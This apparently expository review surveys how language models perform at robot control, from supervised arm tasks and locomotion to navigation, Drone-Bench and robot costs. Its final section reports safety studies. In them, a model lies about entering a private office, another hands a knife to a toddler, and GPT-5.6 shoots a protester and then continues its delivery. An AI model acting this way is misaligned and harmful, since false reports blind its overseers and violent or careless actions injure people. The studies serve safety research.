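Berman and colleagues added three tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. Several language models completed some of them by supervising it, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion.

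A small change to the interface could matter as much as a new model. One tool let the model move a red mark over the image from the arm's camera and look up what object was at that point and how far away it was. With this tool, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps of the whole image made little difference, perhaps because they gave the model too much information at once. Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robot system. Their warning also applies to the failed fetch in the 2026 repeat, where a better way to sense or steer might have changed the result.

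### Direct control of arms and legs

In July 2026, models looked clearly weak at controlling robots directly. When Berman and colleagues had models send movement commands to the kitchen arm without MolmoAct, success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5% (11 of 200 attempts). Newer models were better at reaching and grasping objects but rarely finished a task. No model got a simulated humanoid robot to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the model was thinking.

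Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did much better at controlling arms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested it on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks. Astra chose where each hand should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average, more than any of the 40 publicly listed robot policies in the comparison. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.88% with the same interface.

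The average hides large differences between kinds of task. The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of the 40 policies overall.

| RoboDojo category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended tasks | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Average success rate | 22.48% | 19.34% |

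Astra leads because of two categories, and DM0.5 does better in the other three. Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts at arranging objects to make the largest number, a task on which no public policy reached 5%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, while the best policy managed 78.7%. In one failure, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

The comparison also favours Astra somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the robot policies did not have. This can't explain the gap between Astra and GPT-5.5, since both received the same kind of description.

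The gap between these two OpenAI models is a good example of the abrupt improvement Anthropic had warned of. Nothing in the results suggests that automated AI research caused the gap, and the comparison can't show whether it came from general scaling, robot data or something else. Results for Anthropic's own models give mixed support to its claim about general scaling, which may improve robotics over time without improving every skill in every release. Newer Claude models generally did better in Berman and colleagues' tests, but Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 were roughly level on navigation before Mythos Preview moved ahead. On one task, reaching a goal behind invisible walls, Opus 4.7 scored 3% and Opus 4.6 scored 15%.

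Other tests of Astra also had uneven results. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra clearly outperformed existing methods, but its success depended heavily on the task. It did better when it specified where the hand should go than when it set the angle of each joint. In the *VICTR* pilot, Astra planned well but was limited by physical execution, where policies trained for a particular robot still did better.

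Fast movement remains the hardest part. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra missed an object moving along a conveyor belt, much as Claude had trouble with a rolling ball. The model's slowness is an even clearer problem for legged robots. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 responses from the model, averaging about 40 seconds each. The researchers had to pause the simulation during these waits, which totaled roughly 2 hours 46 minutes, whereas a real robot would have fallen over long before the second response.

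Models can avoid this delay by writing or training a controller that runs without them. Berman and colleagues gave models four hours to train controllers for simulated legged robots, and GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview consistently trained the best ones. Opus 4.7 and several other models also wrote programs that kept a simulated Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds. These results are early progress on custom control policies, which Anthropic had treated as an open question, but the controllers are still far from reliable enough to trust on a real robot. When the researchers let the robot start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

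### Keeping track of where the robot is

A walking controller keeps the robot balanced, but the model still has to track where the robot is. Berman and colleagues asked several models to steer a real Go2 once around an office corridor using only its camera. Every model failed, whatever software the researchers put around it. Some walked the robot past the opening to the next corridor. Others acted as if the robot had already turned when it hadn't, or turned it too far and sent it back the way it came.

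The models seem to have more trouble keeping track of where they are than seeing. In simulated navigation tasks, telling a model which way the robot was facing, as a compass would, improved results in every configuration the researchers tried. Most changes to the camera image did little, although a view from behind the robot helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Models learned to plan a route through a simple L-shaped hallway after a few attempts, but neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a harder course even after twenty practice runs.

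The office task differed from the localisation task in the 2026 repeat, which Opus 4.7 completed quickly in all three runs. In the repeat, Claude wrote a program that calculated the robot's position from sensor data, whereas in the office the model had to keep track of the position itself while looking at pictures. A model can be bad at this and still write software that tracks position, so the two results are compatible even though they seem to clash.

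Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, a later benchmark that tested that kind of software on a harder job, using a small drone to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs divided the job into five sub-tasks, and its staff set a baseline for each by writing software with the help of coding agents. The best of the 15 models tested, Claude Fable 5, reached the baseline on four sub-tasks but not on reconstructing the office from video. With the real drone, errors in its reconstruction led it to mistake a wall for a doorway, so it couldn't get from room to room.

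These figures count the best of ten simulated runs. On average, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three sub-tasks, and Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that reliable performance trails the best performance by about six months. The tests used one office layout, few people and slow flight, so that estimate may not hold elsewhere. Still, the gap suggests that robotics demonstrations showing only a model's best attempt can overstate its reliability.

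Drone-Bench is consistent with Anthropic's view that uplift comes before autonomy, because a model working alone matched much of what people and models had built together. It also complicates the idea that models improve abruptly. Models improved gradually on each sub-task, but the whole job fails if any essential part fails, so success could seem sudden once a later model can reconstruct the office well enough.

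GPT-6 Astra may already avoid some of the navigation failures that Berman and colleagues saw in July. In the Galbot Team's comparisons, it succeeded 92% of the time on a test of following route instructions and 82% of the time when searching for objects, though it took substantial detours while searching. Nobody has reported testing Astra on the office loop with the real Go2, so these scores don't show that it would succeed there.

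### The cost of physical work

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?*, published on 30 September 2026, estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but compete with human labour on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

This study suggests that faster programming won't be enough to bring robots into most workplaces. Opus 4.7 saved hours of work on the robot dog's software, but it didn't remove the need to buy the robot. The study doesn't contradict the finding that models are quickly learning to program robots, because it covers autonomous robots of all kinds, most of which have nothing to do with Claude.

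The 40-year figure depends on past price trends and could easily be wrong. If general models let cheap robots do work that now requires expensive specialised ones, as Isola's argument suggests, the share could grow much faster. Anthropic lists capability, regulation and people's preferences as barriers besides price, and these could slow growth.

### Safe behaviour in a robot

Project Fetch tested whether Claude could help operate a robot, and provided little evidence about how safely a model would behave while controlling one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written versions, but when they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse.

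Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures and warn that these figures are not real-world rates. They conclude that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how safely a model will behave in a robot.

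A model that can't tell what is in front of the robot may do harm without intending to, which could explain the knife incident. Misunderstanding the scene explains the denials less well, because in those cases the model had at least some idea of what it had done. Better vision might therefore prevent incidents like the one with the knife without stopping the denials.

Results also vary between models and scenarios. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, gave models a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then continued its delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. This is reassuring about those three models in those scenarios, but it doesn't show how they would behave in the six that Bhamidipaty and colleagues used.

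Real robots have already had minor accidents under a model's control. Opus 4.6 detected a small bin in front of the Go2, misclassified it as out of the way, and walked the robot into it. One of the robot's legs caught on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone intervened. Zhang and colleagues report that unsafe actions damaged equipment in their hardware tests.

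In each of the two Go2 incidents, a person was close enough to stop the robot. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect growing pressure to remove that person once models become reliable, because supervision will start to look like a burden instead of a safeguard. They argue that people should make this decision deliberately for each use and not on efficiency alone. Drone-Bench can inform only part of that decision, because its baseline measures how well a model does the job, not whether it would report truthfully where the robot had been.
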